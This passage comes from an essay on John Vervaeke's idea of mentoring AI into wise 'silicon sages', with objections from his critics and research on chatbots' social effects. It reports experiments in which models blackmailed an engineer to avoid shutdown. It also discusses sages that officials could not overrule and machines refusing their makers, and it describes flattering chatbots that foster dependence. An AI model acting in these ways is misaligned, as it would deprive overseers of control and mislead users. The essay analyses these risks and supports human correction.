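The first two had come out by early 2024, when Coyne was still writing *Thresholds*. Vervaeke has since spent much of his time on other subjects. The titles of his episodes from February to June 2026, listed on Play Podcasts' *Dr. John Vervaeke*, mention poetry, pilgrimage and Neoplatonism but not AI.

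The book's central comparison is between an AI system and a child. Parents can't write a rule for every situation their daughter will meet, and a child who only obeyed rules wouldn't know what to do when none applied. So parents explain, set an example, correct her and hope that she comes to care about doing right. Vervaeke thinks programmed rules would fail in the same way with a machine that can change itself, because it could reorganise itself beyond its programmers' control. He calls mentoring "the only game in town" for such a machine, but admits that it isn't guaranteed to work.

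Mentoring AI toward wisdom also requires wise mentors. Vervaeke observes that almost any child who is fed, spoken to and not mistreated becomes intelligent, so developers had plenty of human intelligence to copy. Wisdom is much rarer, and he doubts that many of the people building AI have it. According to the description of his May 2025 lecture, Vervaeke argues that people who want wise machines must first become wiser themselves.

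He and Coyne want "the commons" to do this work, and expect neither governments nor companies to do it. By "the commons" they mean ordinary life, where neighbours watch each other's children and help out after a snowstorm. Coyne compares the arrival of an intelligent machine to a new family moving into the street. People greet the family and tell them how things are done, such as, Vervaeke added, "Garbage goes out on Wednesday."

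This is attractive, but only a few companies train frontier models, using computing power that no neighbourhood could afford. People in the commons could still influence the models through what they write, since models learn from the internet. Vervaeke wants people to fill it with more wisdom and rationality, but they would have no control over what a company did with the result.

The psychologist M. J. Crockett doubts that any amount of text would be enough to make AI wise. In *What AI Can't Know*, Crockett argues from Buddhist ethics that compassion cannot be programmed and that people cultivate ethical wisdom in person, "warm hand to warm hand". Vervaeke would agree that compassion cannot be programmed, and he also wants AI to have a body and relationships. But he thinks a machine might be able to take part in cultivating wisdom this way.

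### What would people owe a silicon sage?

In the video essay, as Benzon quotes it, Vervaeke says people must eventually be able to answer the question "What would it be for these machines to flourish for themselves?" Nothing can go well or badly for a spreadsheet itself, only for the person who uses it. A machine that had to keep itself going would have needs of its own, and people could harm it by frustrating those needs. Coyne concludes that we should care for such machines as young or potential persons and stop thinking of them as personal servants.

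If that is right, a company might have a duty not to delete a self-maintaining machine simply because it was disappointing, or make it work without regard for its needs. Parents also expect their children to grow up and make their own choices, so a company that had spent billions raising a wise machine would have to accept that the machine might refuse to work for it.

The duties would begin before anyone built a good sage, because engineers would probably build many failed ones first, and some of those might be able to suffer. This is a strong reason to stop at an earlier threshold, as Vervaeke's framework allows.

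Vervaeke's theory implies that people owe nothing of this kind to today's language models, because the models have no needs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is less certain. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* that the company entertains the idea that Claude might have "some kind of consciousness or moral status". If Vervaeke is wrong that caring requires life, people could already have duties to machines he regards as a pantomime.

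### Greed, imitation and worship

Pageau was the proposal's most persistent critic in the conversation he posted on his website as *The Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argued that warnings don't work because greed and competition drive AI. He pointed out that Elon Musk had called OpenAI's technology the most dangerous thing in the world and then built a rival to it.

Vervaeke agreed about the pressure but disagreed that nobody was listening. He said people inside the AI companies were trying to interest their colleagues in wise AI, though he wouldn't name them. He put the chance of success below 70% but well above zero. He also argued that governments had restrained nuclear weapons once they saw how monstrous the weapons were. When another speaker replied that governments had kept improving them, Vervaeke cited the SALT treaties.

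His better argument is that companies will pay to avoid expensive mistakes. But they will look for the cheapest way, and so far that has meant more training and testing. A company that wants its software to stop losing money has no obvious reason to give it a metabolism. Commercial pressure could therefore produce machines that correct themselves without producing the living machines that Vervaeke thinks could become wise.

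Pageau also thought people could make only things that derive from their own minds, so an AI system would either increase some people's power or live off us like a parasite. He rejected the comparison with children, because a child comes out of our nature and we don't manufacture it. Vervaeke replied that parents make their children culturally as well as biologically, and that some of his own students now surpass him.

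AI's recent results in mathematics support Vervaeke here, since systems trained on human work have gone beyond it. Pageau's objection is stronger about wisdom. He feared that language carries old patterns such as scapegoating, in which a group unites by turning on a victim, and that a model could absorb them without anyone noticing. Vervaeke answered that the same language carries the Buddha's, Plato's and Jesus's challenges to sacrifice, and that people must make sure these reach the training data. But if people have to choose the right material, the machine's wisdom will depend heavily on their own.

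Finally, Pageau worried that people would worship what they had made. The Quebec government had sent his daughter a survey asking whether students would confide in an AI counsellor, which supposedly had no human prejudices. He thought anyone who placed such a machine above people would be handing power to whoever controlled it. Vervaeke agreed about the danger and said cults were already forming around AI. He hoped a machine humble before reality would discourage such cults.

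The history of religion gives little support to that hope, because people can worship a sage who refuses to be a god. Vervaeke's own examples of humility include Jesus, whom Christians worship.

Benzon's doubts were mostly about presentation. He disliked the video's description of Vervaeke as an "Internationally Acclaimed Cognitive Scientist" and Vervaeke's habit of referring to himself in the third person, and he wasn't sure what to make of the appeal to theology. He still thought Vervaeke worth hearing on how AI unsettles people's sense of who they are. He posted before finishing the video, so his remarks aren't a verdict on the proposal.

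### Who would correct the sage?

Safety researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Vervaeke's proposal puts that ability at risk. A silicon sage running a country's hospitals might conclude, after careful thought, that they should stop giving expensive treatment to anyone over eighty. If officials can overrule it, they are still aligning the machine to people, but if they can't, many lives depend on the machine being right.

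Vervaeke's own theory strengthens this objection. On that theory, no mind can get rid of self-deception, so a sage would have blind spots too. It couldn't find all of them by looking harder, so it would need correction from outside.

He provides for this by having the machines correct one another. But machines with the same makers and training data may make the same mistakes and fail to catch them, so people would have to be among the correctors. Vervaeke wants the sages to live in community with people, but that doesn't settle whose judgment should prevail when the two disagree about something that can't be undone.

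Someone would also have to decide that a machine was wise enough to trust. People usually learn this about a doctor or a teacher over years, by seeing what happens to people who take their advice. Smith (2026), in *Wisdom Takes Time. We're Running Out of It*, argues that the old tests for wisdom take time and that self-improving AI leaves less and less time for them. A machine might rebuild itself many times during a ten-year test, so the judges would be approving a version that no longer existed.

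Vervaeke's advice that people should become wiser first is sensible, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. A society choosing its first silicon sage would have no tradition to consult, much like the people he worries about who assemble their own spiritual practices.

### Training character without a body

Some researchers are trying to make AI wiser without making it alive. The comparisons with Vervaeke here are not his own. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) treats metacognition, the ability to monitor and manage one's own thinking, as central. Vervaeke also thinks rationality needs something like metacognition. But a model could learn to recognise when a problem is beyond its ability and ask for help without having anything at stake. If that were enough to make its decisions wise, a self-maintaining body would be unnecessary, as well as expensive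 and dangerous.

Anthropic has moved part of the way from programming to mentoring. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's models should think and act, says Anthropic generally favours "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules". The company hopes Claude will understand its situation well enough to work out the rules for itself. Much of this is close to Vervaeke's own thinking.

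The summary in *Claude's new constitution* also asks the models not to undermine appropriate human oversight "during the current phase of development". Vervaeke would not have written this part about control. Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, points out that the constitution makes Anthropic's decision-making processes the final authority. Parents explain to a small child why the road is dangerous and also hold her hand. The constitution's approach is closer to this than Vervaeke's advice to stop worrying, but it leaves Anthropic to judge when the models have matured.

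Some evidence suggests that explaining works better than drilling. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) followed up earlier tests in which models facing fictional dilemmas sometimes behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. It compared different ways of training older Claude models. One used about 85 million tokens, or pieces of text, of staged temptations resembling the test. Another used only 3 million tokens of text in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice.

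Training on advice improved the test score as much as training on the staged temptations did, with about one twenty-eighth of the material, and it did better on a separate alignment assessment. The researchers also trained a model on stories of AI systems behaving well and documents about the constitution. This cut misbehaviour by more than two-thirds, although the material was unrelated to the test.

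These results favour Vervaeke's preference for mentoring over rules, but they count against his claim that mentoring needs a living pupil. The models had no bodies to maintain, yet learning to reason about other people's dilemmas changed how they behaved in their own. He could correctly reply that good behaviour on a test doesn't show that a model cares, though people may be satisfied with a model that doesn't blackmail them, whether or not it cares.

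But the improvement has to last outside the tests. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on staged temptations had brought blackmail by Claude Sonnet 4.5 close to zero, but the model still misbehaved in situations very different from that training, much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or later models. Vervaeke could say this is to be expected when nobody inside the machine cares about its character. But living people can also behave well at work and badly at home, so inconsistent behavior doesn't show that a system isn't alive. To support his explanation, researchers would have to show that self-maintaining systems carry what they learn into new situations more reliably than ordinary models do.

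## What does he think AI does to people's sense of meaning?

Vervaeke thinks AI is worsening the meaning crisis, the loss of the traditions that once helped people become wise. In his essay on automated information processing, he describes such processing as a late stage of that crisis. He thinks AI gives people more information when what they lack is practice and belonging. It also offers them a semblance of intimacy and unsettles their beliefs about what makes humans special.

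Vervaeke illustrated the gap between information and practice with an experiment he described in *The Psychological Drivers of the Metacrisis*, a conversation recorded in Oxford in September 2023 with the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist and the social theorist Daniel Schmachtenberger. By his account, researchers gave a group of academics every argument for saving for retirement and answered all their questions, but six months later none of them was saving. The researchers then asked them to imagine their future self every day as a family member they loved, and six months after that they were saving. A chatbot can supply the arguments instantly, but on this view that would change very little. It could also lead the daily exercise, so its effect depends largely on how people use it.

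It is hard to say how widespread the crisis is. In Oxford, Vervaeke cited a 2019 British survey in which 80% of people found their lives meaningless. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), he gave a figure of 85% for younger adults, but added that academic questionnaires find most people's lives fairly meaningful. He thinks the studies measure different things and looks instead at signs such as loneliness, depression and anxiety. These have many causes and worried people well before ChatGPT, so they can't show by themselves that AI is deepening the crisis.

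### The virtual exodus

Vervaeke uses video games to explain why artificial worlds attract people. He borrows the idea of a "virtual exodus" from a 2008 book by the economist Edward Castronova and combines it with psychological research that divides meaning in life into coherence, purpose and significance. A game has clear rules, so its world makes sense. It has a goal that gives every small task a point, and players who level up can see that they are getting better.

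Suppose a player then logs off and goes to work, where the rules keep changing, nobody can explain what her reports are for and she can't tell whether she is improving at anything important. Vervaeke concludes that the game attracts her because it supplies what her life lacks. In Oxford he added that games absorb people completely, which gives them a strong taste of "mattering", the sense of connection to something with value beyond oneself.

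On The Great Simplification, he compared this kind of substitute to junk food, which provides calories without nutrition. People have needs they can meet only by becoming someone, for example by growing up or learning to love, but they try to meet these needs by having something instead.

But the attraction of games doesn't prove that players' lives are empty. People with good jobs and close families also play them, and some players make lasting friends. To support Vervaeke's explanation, researchers would have to show that people turn to a substitute because their lives lack something, and that the substitute doesn't provide it. They have begun to do this with chatbots.

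### Does a chatbot's company help?

Vervaeke says people need to matter to others as well as having others matter to them. A companion app can remember a user's job interview and ask how it went, but if the app doesn't care, the user feels that they matter to it when they don't. In Oxford he distinguished between calculating another person's perspective and adopting it because one cares. He and Schmachtenberger were discussing sociopaths, but the distinction also describes what he thinks is wrong with a chatbot's sympathy. The show notes for his Impact Theory interview, *Can We Still Trust Reality?*, mention AI's potential to exploit people's quest for meaning.

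Chatbots can make people feel less lonely for a while. De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that talking to an AI companion helped about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a separate week-long experiment, the companion reduced people's loneliness throughout. Feeling heard explained much of the effect.

The results over a month are less encouraging. Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice chatbots and to different kinds of conversation. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they socialised slightly less. The heaviest users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. The researchers didn't control how much people used the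 chatbot, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial can't show how people would have fared without one.

Kirk and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing Vervaeke's claim in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In randomised trials with 3,532 people, they varied how relationship-seeking a model's behaviour was. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking models less but grew more attached to them and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A month of use had no detectable benefit for their psychological or social health.

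Together these studies fit the junk food comparison better than the stronger claim that chatbots make people lonely. The studies lasted a month at most and used models that companies have since replaced. They also relied largely on self-reports, and someone could feel less lonely while her friendships lapse.

### What is left for people to be?

AI also threatens people's sense of their own importance by doing what they were proud of doing. *The Lost Subject* (Eisenstein, 2026) reports that the mathematician and Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman has stopped taking graduate students. He expects AI to be better at mathematics than mathematicians are within two years, and he doesn't want to give students problems that AI will solve first.

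Vervaeke's theory explains why this would hurt even a student who didn't need the money. A person becomes a mathematician by taking part in a world of problems, teachers and colleagues who care about the answers. If that world no longer needs her, she loses her identity as well as her career. She might keep doing mathematics for its own sake, as people still play chess, but nobody would be waiting for her results.

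In the early 2024 conversation on the channel Climbing Mount Sophia, Vervaeke predicted that some people would give in and become cyborgs. He expected others to try to preserve their humanity by holding on to the experience of having a body and the relationship to something ultimate and mysterious, which nobody can put into statements and feed to a machine.

This is in tension with his own proposal. If people base their dignity on having bodies and a relationship to the ultimate, the silicon sages he imagines would threaten it again, since they would have both. Someone who needed to be special would take little comfort in his hope that the sages would live in community with people.

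### Fitting people to machines

D. C. Schindler, the Catholic philosopher in the 2024 conversation, worried more about people aligning themselves to machines than about aligning machines to people. He pointed out that when a drug relieves part of a psychological disorder, people start to redescribe the mind to suit the drug. He said that AI will increasingly design homes, bus routes and restaurant menus, and that people will adapt to these designs. If they spend their days with a heartless intelligence, they may develop "habits of heartlessness".

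Vervaeke accepted that people might diminish their sense of their own humanity in this way but denied that they had to. There is already some evidence of small adjustments. Yakura and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, found that academics speaking on YouTube began using words common in ChatGPT's output, such as "delve", more often after its release. Picking up a word is a much smaller change than becoming heartless, but people probably made it without deciding to.

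The technology entrepreneur Jordan Hall thinks the outcome depends on who designs the machines. He and Vervaeke recorded *The Future of Governance Part 3* in March 2023, about two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Hall expected everyone to have an AI companion as familiar as a phone. He thought it could be the most powerful teacher people had ever had, but that it could also read years of someone's emails and use that person's way of reasoning to argue for a candidate.

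He called a companion an angel if it had its user's interests at heart and a demon if it did not. He feared that "egregores" would build the demons. An egregore is a collective agent, such as a large corporation, that acts through its members without any of them controlling it. Hall thought people had a short time to steer AI before such institutions took over, as companies had taken over from the hobbyists of the early computer clubs. Vervaeke agreed that this could happen, but objected that the people building AI cared almost exclusively about intelligence.

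Hall was right to worry about persuasion, though personal data may not be the main danger. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Tailoring arguments to the individual made them only slightly more persuasive. Training a model to persuade and prompting it to pack in information had larger effects, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

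### Theology and cults

Vervaeke said in 2024 that theology would become "one of the most important sciences in the future". He thinks people will have to learn to relate to things that exceed them and that they only partly understand. Religions used to teach this, and in his view secular education has stopped teaching it. He also expected the cults he saw forming around AI to get worse.

Religious institutions have taken up the subject. Harvard Divinity School's *Humanity Meets AI Symposium* (2025) examined religion's role in a society that AI is reshaping. Outside the divinity schools, the Berggruen Institute's *Noema VII* (2026) suggests that AI and other sciences are reviving the religious imagination and may bring a new "Axial Age", like the period in the first millennium BC when major religious and philosophical traditions arose. Vervaeke predicted that theology would be central, but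 theologians discussing AI is weaker evidence for this than developers consulting theologians would be.

His prediction about cults has held up better. In *Cybernetic Esoterica* (2026), Nicole Magnolia interviews Erik Davis, who wrote a 1998 book on the mystical side of information technology. Magnolia says people now use language models to communicate with what they feel are oracles, demons and gods, and Davis is surprised by how mainstream this has become. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez collected cases of users who believed they had awakened a spiritual persona in a chatbot and who spread its messages online. These cases don't show how common such groups are, and using a chatbot as an oracle alone doesn't amount to being in a cult.

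The religious impulse toward AI also predates today's chatbots. A scholar of religion interviewed on the podcast Hunger for Wholeness recalls finding roboticists' writing full of talk of immortality and the resurrection of the dead. The engineer Anthony Levandowski founded Way of the Future, a church devoted to AI, years before ChatGPT.

Vervaeke and his friends disagree about what should meet this demand. In Oxford he said he wasn't founding a religion, but that a new one might emerge from communities of practice and would have to differ greatly from existing ones. He wants Neoplatonism and Zen to provide a shared language in which Christians, Buddhists and others could learn from one another and then return to their own traditions. McGilchrist thought people should rely on those older traditions and worried about new "pseudo religious cults".

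Jordan Hall had become a Christian by the time Pageau interviewed him in *The End of Strategy* (2024). In a later podcast, summarised in P2P Foundation's *Jordan Hall on AI, the Commons, and the Church*, Hall rejects the choice between state and market control of AI and proposes the commons and the church as organising principles. The Jim Rutt Show's own description also mentions "intimate AI" and a properly functioning priestly class. Vervaeke also looks to the commons, but he wants a community people can join without converting.

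### The metacrisis

Schmachtenberger uses "metacrisis" for the idea that climate change, nuclear weapons, dangerous AI and other global risks have common causes. McGilchrist thinks the cause is a kind of attention. He argues that the brain's left hemisphere focuses narrowly on things in order to grasp them, while the right keeps a broad watch on everything else. A bird, for example, must look for seeds and watch for hawks at the same time. He thinks modern culture has put the left hemisphere in charge and values whatever gives it more control.

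A company that improves an AI system's test scores and ignores what the system does to its users would fit this description. But researchers can measure differences between the hemispheres in a patient but not in a civilisation, and one can criticise narrow goals without mentioning the brain. As a remedy, McGilchrist wants the right hemisphere to direct the left, whereas Vervaeke wants each to correct the other's biases.

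Schmachtenberger doubted that individual wisdom would be enough. If one country builds an AI weapon, its rivals must build one too or lose. A people who restrained themselves would be vulnerable to those who didn't, so he argued that wisdom must somehow be able to bind power. He asked how better attention and a love of virtue would determine the way companies develop and release AI.

Vervaeke replied that winning isn't people's only motive. People offered $20 from a $60 pot while someone else takes $40 will often refuse, even though nobody then gets anything. He also credited Christianity with turning infanticide from an accepted practice into a horror, and proposed reusing the "machinery of religion" to change whole societies again. These examples show that people can put fairness or holiness before gain. But someone who refuses the money loses $20 and stops the unfair deal, while an AI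 company that stops building could lose its whole business to a rival that carries on. Christianity also took centuries to change Rome, and Schmachtenberger pointed out that people in power had captured it along the way.

### The sorcerer and the sage

In a conversation with the Irish writer Mahon McCann, Vervaeke advised AI developers to replace the myth of the sorcerer with that of the sage. In a 2024 discussion with Schindler that helps explain the contrast, Vervaeke said that the ancient Greeks condemned sorcery but carefully cultivated divination. Schindler said that the sorcerer tries to use higher powers for his own purposes and ends up being used by them, whereas the diviner tries to listen. A developer who followed Vervaeke's advice would ask what a powerful system is good for before asking what it can do. The advice is sound, but Schmachtenberger's objection still applies, since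 employers may reward developers who act like the sorcerer.

Jonathan Pageau, the icon carver in that discussion, described a modest way AI might help people toward insight. He and the psychologist Jordan Peterson, a former colleague of Vervaeke's at Toronto, had both tried ChatGPT as a guide to symbolism. Pageau found it good at suggesting connections he hadn't noticed between images. But he thought the insight was his own, and that the same answers would be gibberish to someone who lacked it.

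There is better evidence that chatbots can reduce self-deception. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello and colleagues (2024) had 2,190 Americans talk with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Vervaeke tends to stress how little statements can do for a foolish person, but well-chosen statements helped a fair amount in this study. He could answer that the participants corrected one belief without getting better at noticing how they deceive themselves.

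Chatbots can also make self-deception worse. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives. Those who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, which gives companies a reason to keep the flattery.

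Developers could train a chatbot to challenge its users instead, and Vervaeke's account of role models suggests that this might help. In Oxford he said that people trying to become better are most likely to succeed if they have internalised a sage. People can do this with Socrates, whom they know only from books, so the sage needn't be present or alive. But Socrates' admirers also remember how he lived and died. A chatbot can ask his questions, but it has no life like his for people to imitate. Someone who used it to examine her conduct would also still need friends to tell her whether she had changed, for example whether she had stopped interrupting them.
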